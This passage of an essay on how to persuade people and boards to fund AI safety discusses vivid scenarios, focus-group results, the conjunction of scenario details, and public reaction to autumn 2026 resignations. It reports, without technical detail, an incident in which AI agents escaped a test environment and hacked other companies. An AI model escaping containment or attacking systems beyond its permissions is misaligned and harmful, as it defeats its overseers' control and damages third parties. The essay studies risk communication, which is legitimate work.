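Advocates who use a hedge argument ask people to pay for protection against a danger they barely describe. Some writers think that sceptics need to be able to picture the danger first. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) subtitled his post *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* "We need to make skeptics properly ..." In an earlier interview, *This top economist's P(doom) just shot*, Smith told Liron Shapira that safety advocates like him failed in Washington because they addressed policymakers as if they were debating on an internet forum.

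Experimental evidence supports describing AI risks vividly. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Both raised concern, but the victim's story raised it more, apparently because readers found it more vivid. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, although it was the only one not taken from the news. This suggests that a story can raise concern about a danger that has not happened yet. However, the study measured concern, and people who are concerned may still be unwilling to pay for AI safety.

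Specific detail does not always make a scenario believable. Trippenbach and his colleagues doubt that scenarios such as *AI 2027* move the public, because people underestimate exponential growth and so find the events unrealistic. They also think people engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

A real incident may solve that problem. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In July, the researchers argued that AI could be catastrophic, citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

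Before the August sessions, more details emerged about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. The researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified and now found dangers plausible that had sounded like conjecture in July.

Engagious doesn't name a sponsor or give the number of participants. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the difference. The comparison is still useful because both scripts warned of similar dangers, yet conservatives who distrusted an executive's prediction responded to an event.

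Another result from July is closer to the hedge argument than anything in the larger tests. Participants supported six policies, including compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Evidently, people can back safety measures without believing a forecast of catastrophe. But the participants had also heard about jobs, children and data centres, and may have supported the policies because of those issues.

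A specific scenario can persuade people for a good reason, but it can also persuade them by seeming more likely than it is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI agent will cause a serious disaster by 2030. The director describes a disaster that strikes hospitals, begins with a stolen password and happens in winter. If a disaster would have these features with independent probabilities of 20%, 30% and 25%, the chance of the one described is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.075%. Each detail makes the scenario less likely but easier to imagine, so listeners may think it more likely.

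The board might also pay to prevent only the disaster it can picture. It could buy better password protection for hospitals and turn down the research, much as American preparedness money after 2001 went mostly to preparing for terrorism. The director can reduce both problems by presenting the scenario as one example and basing the case for the budget on the wider range of possible disasters. A scenario used this way is compatible with a hedge argument.

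### The autumn of 2026

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Within a week his post had 170 million views. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and his reply had 42 million views.

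Smith recounts that politicians and executives responded quickly. Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to ban superintelligence. Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in AI progress, and Musk and Altman soon agreed with him.

Very little of what Coxon and Hubinger said was new. Smith points out that Geoffrey Hinton left Google over similar fears in 2023 and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. Hubinger's estimate was no more alarming than many in Grace's survey of AI researchers. Similar warnings therefore got very different responses in different years, and their wording can't explain much of the difference.

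Smith isn't sure what does. His candidates are the Hugging Face incident, AI solving a famous math problem, and a general sense that AI had become much smarter. Luck may have helped too, since a few early shares can decide which of many similar posts spreads.

These events weaken the claim that extinction risk cannot mobilise people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* supported that claim with a February 2026 protest that drew about 300 people, then the largest held by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk. Around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. That is still a small crowd, given that a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town had gathered over 1,800 signatures.

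The hedge argument had no success in the autumn either. Hubinger gave a forecast, and Coxon made a direct accusation without admitting much doubt. Coxon also complained that executives and senior researchers phrase their fears carefully in the press to sound sensible. Someone who shares his suspicion may hear "nobody knows how likely a disaster is" as another careful phrase. But a post that spreads among millions of strangers serves a different purpose from a memo to ten people who have to approve a budget, and the same tone may not work for both.

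Views also measure attention, which is cheaper than money. The American AI testing centre still had only its $10 million a year in November.

Even so, events seem to have changed more minds than wording has. Lindahl's two texts produced almost identical average support, while support for regulating AI among American local officials rose by 18 percentage points between surveys taken before and after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is rough because the rise among officials wasn't measured in a randomized experiment. But it fits what security chiefs told Moore's team about how breaches at other companies affected their own budgets.

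The director could tell the board about the Hugging Face incident, which shows that AI agents can get out of a test environment and do damage, as neither a 10% estimate nor a range of 1% to 20% does. The board still wouldn't know how likely a much larger disaster is, so the director would also need a forecast or a hedge argument to explain why the company should spend $50 million.
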